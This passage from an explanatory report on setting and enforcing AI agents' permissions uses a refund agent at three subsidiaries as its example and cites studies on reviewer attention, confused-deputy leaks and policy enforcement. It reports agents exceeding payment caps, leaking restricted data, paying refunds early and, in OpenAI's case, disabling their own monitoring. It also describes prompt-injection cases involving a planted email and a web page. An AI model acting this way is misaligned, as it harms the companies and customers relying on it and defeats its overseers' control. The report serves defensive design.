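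St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied it had received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but police don't see every violation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

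There is only weak evidence that the assistant's distance from Austin caused the mistake. The assistant had to say what was in front of the car, which someone in Michigan could in principle see as well as someone in Texas. Markey's office raises the possibility that a slow connection delivered outdated information, and asks whether the assistant held an American driving license. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine one, but this assistant did not work there. In its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it trains its overseas assistants in local road rules.

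The car in Austin followed the wrong answer, even though the letter also says that a car can reject an assistant's advice. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the agent will catch a reviewer's mistakes. The ask-or-act calculation in the previous section assumed correct answers, so it needs to allow for reviewers' errors.

That allowance matters most when the operator tries to save time on each referral. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and speed, and they answer within seconds, although nothing suggests that the assistant in this case was hurrying. Suppose reviewers at Birch cut their time from four minutes to two, and their wrong answers rise from 2% to 10% as a result. With 12 referrals an hour, the company saves 24 minutes, worth $16 at $40 an hour, but makes about one more wrong decision an hour. If each wrong decision costs $400, the added errors cost far more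 than the $16 saved.

### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

Estimates should also separate referrals caused by the site from those that would happen anywhere. The closest thing to a public breakdown is the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, which covers its coding agent Claude Code. The table lists the most common reasons for referral, and its last column suggests how each might depend on the site.

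| Reason | Share | Possible link to the site |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stops** | | |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The site may have a preferred approach |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Staff may control access to the tests |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A colleague might know what the person meant |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | Sites control access differently |
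| To get approval | 11% | Sites require approval for different actions |
| **Person interrupts** | | |
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Some of the context is local |
| Because the agent is slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Probably little |
| Because they have enough help to continue alone | 7% | Probably little |
| To take the next step themselves | 7% | The site may reserve some steps for people |
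| To change the requirements | 5% | Probably little |

The categories show what people spend their oversight on, but not how much sites differ, because the published figures combine all sites. The figures are shares of stops, not stops per task, so a site where the agent stopped twice as often for every reason would have the same percentages. They also don't show how long each stop took, which could range from a click to an hour's discussion.

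An operator can get a better answer by giving the same agent similar tasks at two sites, such as Birch and Alder, and counting the stops per hundred tasks. If Birch has 12 and Alder has 5, and nearly all the difference is in requests for missing context, missing local knowledge is the likely cause. If the difference is in complaints that the agent is slow, writing down more of Birch's rules won't help.

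The mix of tasks has to be similar because the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users' experience matters too. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Whether oversight appears to fall or rise with experience therefore depends on whether an operator counts only approvals or only interruptions.

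At Anthropic, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The model, the product and the users' habits could all have contributed to these changes. The figures also come from a single company whose staff know the agent unusually well, so they don't show how many interventions the same agent would need in its first month elsewhere.

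### How carefully people review

Even a well-staffed queue may catch few errors if people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the company's decision to replace most approval prompts with an automated check. Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

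To measure attention directly, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

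The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the automated check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so adding the testers would have improved on the automated check by only about half a percentage point.

The testers also became less attentive with repetition, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewing refunds is similar, a surge would make reviews worse as well as slower. Each of Birch's two reviewers normally sees about 48 referrals in an eight-hour day. During the strike, each would reach the fiftieth in less than three and a half hours. But deciding on a refund takes more thought than clicking through commands, so the drop might be smaller.

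Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could do without the prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and knew little about what was normal there. An engineer guarding a company's live database would probably be more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the automated check blocks harmless ones, which can also create work for people.

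The company's data from real use also favor the automated check, but they have their own limitations. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

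People can still be useful reviewers. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may have been matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a proposal than with a single command. A referral at Birch should therefore set out what the customer wants, which rule applies, what the agent proposes and what it doesn't know. An automated check can handle routine approvals if someone tells it what is normal at the site.

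An operator can measure reviewers' attention by adding test cases to the queue, each with a proposal known to be wrong and set up so that approving it has no effect. Birch has 96 referrals a day, so one test case for every 50 referrals would give about 40 a month. If reviewers caught 30 of the 40, their estimated catch rate would be 75%, give or take 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from habitual approval.

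### Whether better models will remove the demand

Better models might make this planning unnecessary. The decline in interventions at Anthropic supports that view, as does Waymo's letter to Markey's office. Waymo writes that requests per mile have fallen materially and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers, but it gives no figures for either claim. The automated check shows that software can take over some of the reviewing too.

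Fewer requests per task don't necessarily mean less oversight work in total. A fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session reduces total interventions only if the number of sessions grows by less than 64%, and companies use agents more as the agents improve. Waymo, for example, carried paying passengers in six American cities in February 2026 and was deploying cars to 15 by August. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response.

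Better models may also reduce ordinary referrals without reducing the surges. Suppose a new model cuts Birch's ordinary referral share from 3% to 1%. Ordinary referrals then take only 0.27 of a reviewer's time, so the company keeps one reviewer. If the next strike still raises the share to 30%, that reviewer clears 15 cases an hour and falls behind by 105 cases every hour. The company would be worse prepared for a strike than it was with the old model.

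San Francisco had another citywide exception 11 months after the blackout. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams during a November storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Knowing which areas had lost power would not have helped the cars identify those streets. More remote assistants might not have helped much either, so this was a reason to pause the service rather than hire more staff.

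A very capable model might handle such surges better. It could combine a hundred customers' questions about the same strike into one referral to the finance manager, with a suggested answer. That would remove most of the extra referrals, and it is probably the best reason to expect the need for human oversight to fall. But someone with authority over the company's money would still have to decide whether Birch pays for late parcels.

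Until someone at Birch has made that decision, the operator can limit how much work the agent takes on. Two reviewers can clear 30 referrals an hour, so when the agent refers 30% of its tasks, they can keep up with only 100 tasks an hour. If the agent keeps accepting 400 an hour, it will promise customers reviews that the reviewers don't have time to do.

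## Deciding what the agent may do alone at each site

A limit of 100 tasks an hour keeps the reviewers at Birch from falling behind, but it doesn't determine which of those tasks the agent may finish by itself. The simplest way to decide that is with a list of allowed tools. The same list would let the refund agent look up orders, issue refunds and send replies at all three subsidiaries.

That list would not have prevented either of the agent's mistakes in the opening example. Paying $400 at once is correct at Alder but breaks the rule at Birch, even though the call to the payment software is identical. At Birch, the payment is right only after the customer has declined credit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of recent research, distinguishes what an agent can invoke, which depends on the available tools, from what it is allowed to do, which depends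 on authorization.

### A formal account of context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define what an authorization decision depends on. They call it the execution context:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

- p is the request that started the task, such as a customer's message.
- Tr is the trajectory, the list of actions so far with their results. At Birch it shows whether the customer has declined credit.
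- M is the agent's memory, including the operator's standing instructions.
- E is the state of outside systems, such as the order database.
- S is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed. A logged-in user belongs to it, but a web page doesn't.
- G is a graph of who may reach what. It links a customer to her own orders but not to anyone else's.

An action is secure in its context if it has four properties. *Task alignment* means that the user's goal is one the agent may pursue and that the steps so far serve it. *Action alignment* means that the next action serves it too. An agent that switches on a microphone to help it suggest recipes fails this test. *Source authorization* means that the instructions behind the action come from confirmed sources, and *data isolation* means that information goes only where the graph permits. In symbols, action a is secure if and only if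 all of these hold:

1. o ∈ O and H(Tr, o) = 1 (task alignment)
2. H(a, Tr, o) = 1 (action alignment)
3. for every source s of the instructions, s ∈ S or H(a, Tr, o) = 1 (source authorization)
4. for every flow of data from s to s′, G contains the link (s, s′) (data isolation)

Here o is the goal expressed in the request, O is the set of allowed goals, and H is 1 if the steps or the action serve the goal and 0 otherwise.

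The "or" in condition 3 allows for a user who wants the agent to obey a web page, as in "follow this recipe". But condition 2 already requires H(a, Tr, o) = 1, so condition 3 holds whenever condition 2 does. In one of the framework's own examples, a recipe page tells the agent to pay with a particular card. Paying serves the goal of buying ingredients, so the action is secure under the formula, but Siu and colleagues class it as a violation because only the user may choose the card. Their verdict seems right, so the formula needs a stricter source check for choices like this one.

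Local rules also fit the formula awkwardly. The goal o comes from the user's request, and if a Birch customer asks for a refund, paying it immediately meets that goal. Birch's rule matters only if the operator's instructions count as a second goal that the agent's steps must serve. Siu and colleagues treat instructions this way when they discuss customers who ask an agent to ignore them, but an operator would have to do so for every request.

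The formula assumes ideal judgments. No existing tool can reliably determine which text caused an action or whether the action serves a goal, so real defences approximate these judgments with fixed rules or another model. For someone setting permissions, the framework is most useful as a list of facts they may have to include in a permission.

### What a permission has to specify

A usable permission covers six things. The table takes Alder's as an example.

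| Part | Alder's permission | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Issue a refund | The agent cancels the order or changes a price |
| Object | An order delivered in the past 90 days | It pays for a coat bought six years ago |
| Amount | Up to $500 per order in total | A $900 claim arrives as two claims for $450 |
| Requester | The account holder | A stranger collects the money |
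| Purpose | Goods returned, faulty or never delivered | It pays to calm an angry customer |
| Duration | Until March 31 | The permission outlives the policy |

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent can easily overlook the original requester's permissions. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in a simulated company. An employee's assistant could open only a public directory, so it sent a planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security that could read full records. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist never asked what the employee was allowed to see, although it could have. Its instructions favored complete answers, which encouraged leaks. When the researchers attached the employee's permissions to the question, there were no leaks in 20 runs with one model.

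Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The refund agent can open every customer's orders, so what it may do must depend on what the person asking may see. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving an agent separate credentials for separate contexts. With one credential per subsidiary, the agent could not use its authority at Alder to pay a customer of Birch.

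### Defaults, inheritance and conflicts

No list of permissions covers everything, so the operator has to choose a default for unlisted actions. Allowing them requires a complete list of prohibitions, and refusing them means the agent will turn away customers with good claims if a needed permission is missing. Having the agent ask a person avoids both problems but takes up reviewers' time. The default can also vary with the harm a mistake would do. The refund agent might look up a delivery date freely, ask before it pays or promises anything, and refuse to send customer data outside the company.

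Each site also inherits rules from head office. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines an agent's access as an intersection of conditions. In its example, a user gives an agent his authority for one hour. The agent may open a folder only if the user may open it and the agent is working in the part of the organization the folder belongs to. If either condition lapses, the access ends. An agent that delegates to another agent can pass on no more authority than it has.

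For amounts, the intersection is the smallest limit. If head office allows refunds of up to $1,000, the supervisor who delegated to the agent may approve up to $800, and Alder's limit is $500, the agent may refund up to $500. If the supervisor leaves and nobody takes over the delegation, the agent may not issue any refunds.

Prohibitions from head office should apply automatically at every new site. Permissions are riskier to pass down, because a site may have a rule that head office has never heard of, like Birch's credit offer. A small inherited permission is a reasonable compromise, since it lets the agent start work while limiting the harm an unknown rule can lead to.

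When two rules conflict, the agent could follow the stricter one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that works this way, with "never" overriding "ask" and "ask" overriding "allow". A new rule then can't accidentally widen what the agent may do. But the agent would also ignore Birch's exception for recalled heaters, because the rule to offer credit first is stricter. The method also doesn't settle the case of the faulty kettle, where Birch requires an offer of credit and head office forbids one.

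The company therefore needs an order of precedence. One that settles both cases is:

1. Head office's prohibitions override everything else.
2. A site's written exception overrides the site's general rule.
3. Among the rules that remain, the strictest wins.
4. If that gives no answer, the agent asks.

### Exceptions and expiry

A person should be able to grant an exception only for something they could have approved without the agent. An Alder supervisor whose limit is $800 can approve a $700 refund but not one for $5,000. The supervisor must also say whether the exception covers one customer or all similar cases. A lasting change should have a second approver, because a mistake in it affects every later case. Ibrahim and Li allow for this with delegations that take effect only when several people agree.

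It is safer to end a permission on a fixed date than to tie its end to an event. If the finance manager at Birch lets the agent refund late parcels "until the strike ends", somebody has to notice that it has ended and tell the agent. A renewable seven-day permission expires even if everyone forgets about it. A new version of the model is another reason to end a permission, because the evidence for granting it came from the old version.

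Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing a permission early stops later actions but doesn't recall information that has reached its recipient or cancel a request already sent to another service. If a payment times out just before the permission is withdrawn, the agent is no longer allowed to retry it, but the company still has to find out whether the payment went through.

### The refund agent's permissions at three sites

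The table of rules collected earlier had several gaps. Suppose Birch's finance manager has since set a limit of $400, but Cedar's account manager hasn't replied.

| | Head office | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without asking | $100 per order where a site has set no limit | $500 per order | $400 per order | No limit set, so $100 |
| Before paying | Never offer credit for faulty goods | No condition | Offer credit, except for faulty or recalled goods | No condition |
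| Before refusing | No condition | No condition | No condition | Account manager telephones large customers |
| Total for one customer | $600 a quarter across all sites | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Who may ask | Account holder | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Who grants exceptions | Finance director | Supervisor | Finance manager | Account manager |
| Where no rule applies | Ask | Ask supervisor | Ask finance manager | Ask account manager |
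| Ends | When replaced | March 31 | March 31 | After 30 days |

Three customers, one at each site, return a working toaster oven that cost $400. At Alder, the agent refunds the money. At Birch, it offers credit and refunds the money if the customer declines. At Cedar, it asks the account manager. A Birch customer with a faulty $80 kettle gets a refund at once. When Cedar's largest account misses the deadline, the agent hands the case to the account manager instead of sending a refusal.

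That last case works only if the agent can tell which customers are large. The account manager could mark them in the customer database, which would also show how much of the habit staff can put into words.

If Cedar gets 200 valid requests a month for amounts between $100 and $400, referring them because the site's limit is missing costs $1,200 a month at $6 each. The account manager could save most of that by answering one question about the limit.

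### Information and authority

Much of what the agent reads affects its choices without changing what it may do. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant may send a report to one approved contact at a partner company, and a trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice. The assistant needs this information to use its permission. Another document contains a request to copy Bob as well. Following that request would require a wider permission, which the document's author may have no authority to give.

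Restricting the form of an answer doesn't determine who may give it. A system might ask a source whether a draft is approved for release and accept only "yes" or "no". That leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but the system would still release a confidential draft if a source without the authority to approve it answered "yes".

A useful test is whether a text helps the agent choose among actions it may already take or would add a new one. The photograph of the torn shirt helps the agent choose, while an email claiming that a supervisor has raised the limit to $900 would add a new action. A company can also give a source limited authority in advance, for example by letting the agent follow a manager's task list as long as the table permits every task.

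As information passes between agents, a tentative remark can come to look like an approval. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, a finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount. The pricing committee had to approve the discount but had not seen the request. Agents then turned the discussion into a summary, a customer record, a forecast and an email. Of the 146 first summaries that the researchers could score, 137 omitted or misstated how tentative his remark was. In 38 of 150 runs, the email to the customer misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. The customer record contributed to the problem because none of the four options in its status field meant that one manager favored the idea. A field for the approver's name, left empty until someone approves, would show that approval was missing.

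Agents also interpret their operators' instructions too broadly. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Before an agent asks for more authority, it should look for a way to do the job with the permissions it already has. Zhou and Zhang express this as choosing a plan π that is good enough for the task and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is now the set the agent holds. To check a fault, the refund agent could read the customer's entire correspondence with the company or ask for a photograph. If a photograph is enough, the agent doesn't need permission to read the correspondence.

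### When people write the rules themselves

Yan tested whether ordinary users are better protected when they set an agent's permissions in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

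One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had not cleared, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The agent then followed those rules.

| | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Wrote own rules |
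|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people helped by the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

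The rules seldom settled whether an action could go ahead. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Some approvals contradicted what participants had said shortly before. Their rules led the agent to ask about 56 actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

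The third group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Part of that gap is because the third group never saw the actions its rules had already blocked. But even counting those, 60% of overreach went ahead, so the blocking can't explain the whole difference. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that anything reaching them has passed a check, but this is a guess, since Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

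Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many travelers would welcome. That action doesn't account for the result, since approval rates without it are 32%, 40% and 61%. The study is a weak guide to what happens with real money, because nothing was at stake and the session took about 11 minutes.

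The categories were probably too broad. For spending, "ask" was a sensible answer because "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport and "always allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. But the breadth of the categories doesn't explain the choices about private information. Every action there was overreach, so "never" would have had no downside, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", though they couldn't know in advance which cases would come up.

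A finance manager at Birch has an advantage over these participants, because the company's past refunds show which cases will come up. Before choosing "ask", the manager can count how many of last month's requests the agent would have asked about. If nearly all of those questions would have had the same answer, the manager can make that answer the rule.

Available products don't make it easy to set an agent's permissions for each site. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals try to save users effort, eleven express permissions in a precise formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgment. None fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

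The commercial agents were better at letting users change their settings, but they tended either to ask constantly or to let a model decide without showing the user. For example, the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner also found no way within the app to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder. These products change quickly, so an operator should test whether a permission can be withdrawn before relying on it. The survey is also about individual users' preferences, whereas a company with three subsidiaries must also combine rules from several people.

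### Within every limit but over the total

Permissions that are each sensible alone can together allow something the company forbids. Ma and colleagues tested this with five customer service agents, each of which could pay a customer up to $20 without approval. The employee handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but nothing enforced the cap. A simulated customer contacted all five agents within 12 days, asked each for compensation and didn't mention the earlier payments.

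The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though every payment was within the $20 limit. All ten models tested broke the cap at least once. In one run, a customer had already received $15, $20 and $5, which came to exactly $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15, bringing it to $65.

Both agents had seen the total, so missing information can't be the only cause. The test also encouraged them to pay, because checking the payment history used up much of the time allowed for a ticket, and payments raised the satisfaction scores by which some agents were judged. The 78% failure rate applies to those conditions rather than to customer service in general. After the researchers changed the workflow, the total stayed within $40 in all 20 new runs, which used a single model.

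The refund agent has the same problem. A customer of all three subsidiaries could collect $500 at Alder, $400 at Birch and $100 at Cedar, for a total of $1,000, although head office's limit is $600. Giving each site a $200 share would keep the total within the limit, but a customer who buys only at Alder would need a referral to get more than $200.

A shared record avoids this waste. Before paying, the agent reserves the payment amount from the customer's remaining $600. Zhou and Zhang stress that checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both see $300 left and both spend it. If a payment times out, the amount stays reserved until someone knows whether it went through.

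One company can require this of every agent it runs. If the courier's agents also compensate customers for late parcels, the total depends on an agreement between the two companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of deployment, because neither company can impose controls on the other's agents.

### Two older practices

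Companies limited what a capable system or person could do at a given place long before they had AI agents. Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is built to drive itself. These can include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Outside those conditions, the car must hand over control or stop safely.

An operator can likewise write down the agent's conditions before it starts work and give it a safe action for when they no longer hold. But an operational design domain describes where a car is able to drive, so a car on a dry, mapped street is within its domain whoever ordered the ride. The refund agent's permission depends on who is asking and why. A car can also detect rain or its own position, but the refund agent has no comparable way to detect an unwritten convention. Even for cars, the edge of the domain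 can be hard to detect. During the San Francisco blackout, a single car could detect a dark traffic signal but not the backlog of requests that would delay a response to its own.

Hospitals use something closer to a permission table. A medical license lets an American doctor practice throughout a state, but each hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform there. A surgeon might have permission to remove gallbladders but not to use the surgical robot, and would have to apply again at another hospital. Colleagues typically review a doctor's first cases under a new permission, and the hospital reconsiders the whole list every few years. In an emergency, a doctor may go beyond the list to save a patient.

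This practice separates general competence from permission at a site, and an operator of agents should do the same. But it relies on assumptions that hold better for doctors than for agents. A surgeon's skill changes slowly, so last year's record is good evidence about this year, whereas a model update can change an agent overnight. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, but an agent can repeat an error in hundreds of cases before anyone notices. A surgeon can also lose their license, which gives them a reason to turn down doubtful cases. The hospital can leave the choice of patients largely to the surgeon's judgment, but an operator can't give that discretion to agents that pay customers because they asked politely.

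### How detailed to make the permissions

More detailed permissions reduce referrals but take work to maintain. Suppose Alder's supervisor approves 30 refunds a month of between $500 and $800 for unopened goods and never refuses one. Permitting the agent to approve these itself would save $180 a month in referrals. If the new permission takes three hours to write and test, at $40 an hour, and half an hour a month to keep up to date, it costs $120 up front and $20 a month, so it pays for itself in the first month. If Cedar gets only two such requests a month, the same permission would save $12 a month and cost $20 a month to maintain, so only Alder should adopt it.

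The calculation assumes that the supervisor's approvals were careful. If they were habitual, some may have been mistakes, and the new permission would let the agent repeat those mistakes without asking. Before granting it, the company should check how carefully the supervisor reviews requests, using test cases like those suggested for Birch's reviewers.

Each new rule can also conflict with the existing ones. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, and forty form 780. Most pairs don't interact, but someone has to find the ones that do. The order of precedence reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it, because applying it can resolve a conflict in a way nobody intended.

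Detailed permissions are also of limited use if the software can't check the details. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service would also accept that credential if the agent sent the summary to Bob. Birch's payment software has the same weakness if it can check the amount of a refund but not whether the customer declined credit. The finance manager can still write the condition into the agent's instructions, but must then rely on the agent to follow it.

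For actions the company can't undo, such as deleting records or sending customer data to outsiders, a separate, narrow permission is worth having even if it never prevents a referral. For other actions, the operator can start with a few broad permissions with low limits, and split one only when its referrals or errors fall into a recognizable group. The operator can usually remove permissions the agent hasn't used for several months, because they still need upkeep and an attacker could still exploit them.

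## Enforcing a site's permissions while the agent works

Written instructions alone may not keep the agent at Birch within its permissions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such instructions work in three tests of specialised agents. In 20% to 78% of tasks, agents given the rules only in their instructions broke rules that ordinary code could have enforced. In one of the tests, replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. But a company that must prevent every wrong deletion needs a check that works whatever the agent does.

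Agents may rarely need to be stopped in some kinds of work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. Agents with a neutral instruction file and no check crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. But when a check was in place, one agent ran into it seven times in a single step.

To compare four kinds of check, imagine that a Birch customer wants $350 back for a coffee machine because it is too loud. The machine is no louder than others of its model, so it isn't faulty, and Birch requires an offer of credit before a refund. The agent skips the offer and calls the payment tool. A good check would stop this payment, then allow it once the customer has declined credit.

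| Mechanism | Who writes the policy | When | What checks each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | People at the site | Before the agent starts work | Code |
| Conseca | A model | At the start of each task | Code |
| CSAgent | A model, with corrections from developers | Before the agent starts work | Code, after a model has identified the user's intent |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Administrators, in prose | Before the agent starts work | A second model |

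### Fixed rules checked by code

An ordinary program runs each time the agent calls the payment tool, and passes the call on only if these conditions hold:

- The amount is at most $400.
- The person asking is the account holder.
- The refund keeps the customer's total for the quarter within $600.
- The order record shows that the customer declined credit, or that the product is faulty or recalled.

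The coffee machine doesn't meet the last condition, so the program blocks the payment and returns the reason to the agent. The agent offers credit, the customer declines, a tool records the answer, and the second attempt succeeds.

The program can check a condition only if it is stored as a value in a record, and it can't verify that the record is true. The service desk should mark products as faulty, because if the agent does it, the rule depends on the agent's judgment again. The program will also wrongly block a customer whose machine is faulty if the service desk hasn't processed the report yet.

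Hong and colleagues found that agents completed as many tasks with such checks as without them, and often more, despite the common objection that checks stop agents from finishing their work. One likely reason is that a refusal with a clear explanation lets the agent try a permitted alternative before it finishes with the wrong result.

A limit in code caps the damage an agent can do, but the agent can still make bad decisions within that limit. Stettler and colleagues had a user demand an immediate $1,200 refund from support agents whose limit was $500. Agents that could call the refund tool directly, with no limit in the software, paid out in 54 of 60 runs. With the limit in the software, no refund above $500 went through, although the agent attempted one in only one run. In nine runs the agent should have referred the case but instead paid $500, which the code allowed even though the customer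 hadn't agreed to accept that amount.

### Delivering a rule, following it and enforcing it

Stettler and colleagues' product, Skilder, combines checks of this kind with role-specific instructions. An agent starts with a short list of roles, such as first-line support or billing. When it loads one, it receives that role's instructions and tools, and the server rejects calls to any other tool. The company decides at the start of the session which roles the agent may load.

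Their refund-ladder test resembles Birch's credit rule. After a service outage, the agent must check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50% service credit. It may refund up to $500 only if the customer declines that too. Six models ran each version five times, so each cell in this table covers 30 runs.

| Setup | Made the first offer correctly | Offered credit correctly when pressed for a refund | Paid a refund too early | Completed the whole ladder |
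|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible | 22 | 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Coordinator with specialist agents | 12 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Roles | 19 | 19 | 5 | 25 |
| All tools visible, with a check on the order of steps | | | 0 | 27 |
| Roles, with the same check | | | 0 | 24 |

In the test of the first offer, the agents retrieved the policy in 89 of 90 runs. However, the experimenters had told them where to look, so agents in a real company would probably fail to retrieve it more often.

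Following the policy was much harder. Some agents told the customer about the extension but never called the tool that records the offer. At Birch, a mistake like this would leave the program waiting for a credit offer that the agent had already made.

The check stopped every early refund. It blocked attempts in 20 of 60 runs, and in 14 of those the agent then completed the missing steps and made a valid refund. In the other six it didn't recover, so a correct refusal can still leave a customer without an answer.

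The check worked equally well with and without roles, so these results support enforcement more than role-based delivery. The main benefit of roles is that they prevent agents from using tools outside their role. For example, no agent restricted to the support role could delete accounts when a user claimed that a manager had approved it. But on ordinary tasks, agents using roles passed 198 of 240 runs, compared with 229 for agents that saw all the tools, mostly because two of the cheaper models struggled to load the right role. The access-control layer was also simulated, so the test doesn't show how the live product would perform.

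### Policies generated for each task

An assistant that does any task on a computer would need far more rules than Birch's four. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, therefore have a language model write a policy for each task. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

1. The policy model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions.
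2. It lists which tools the task may use and with what inputs, and gives a reason for each limit. For a request to answer urgent work emails, it allowed messages from the user to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject, and forbade deleting any email.
3. Code checks each action against this policy. If it refuses one, it returns the reason to the agent.

In tests on 20 tasks with files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro (now an old model), the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes. Conseca's wrong refusals mostly blocked harmless steps that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent then got stuck.

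Conseca's security test used a planted email asking for messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test is a good demonstration of a policy that depends on the task, but one planted email is too few to measure how often the method fails.

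For the coffee machine, Conseca could allow one refund of up to $350 on that order and nothing else, which is stricter than Birch's fixed rules. But it would probably let the agent skip the credit offer. The policy model could account for the offer only if someone had included Birch's rule in the trusted information. Even then, Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones, so it couldn't require the offer to come first unless the payment call itself showed that the offer had been made. Its design also assumes that the person making the request can be trusted, and at Birch that person is a customer who wants money.

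Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two limits as fundamental. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the task. The model also can't predict which actions a task needs when they depend on information it isn't allowed to access, such as when a user asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

### Policies prepared in advance for each intent

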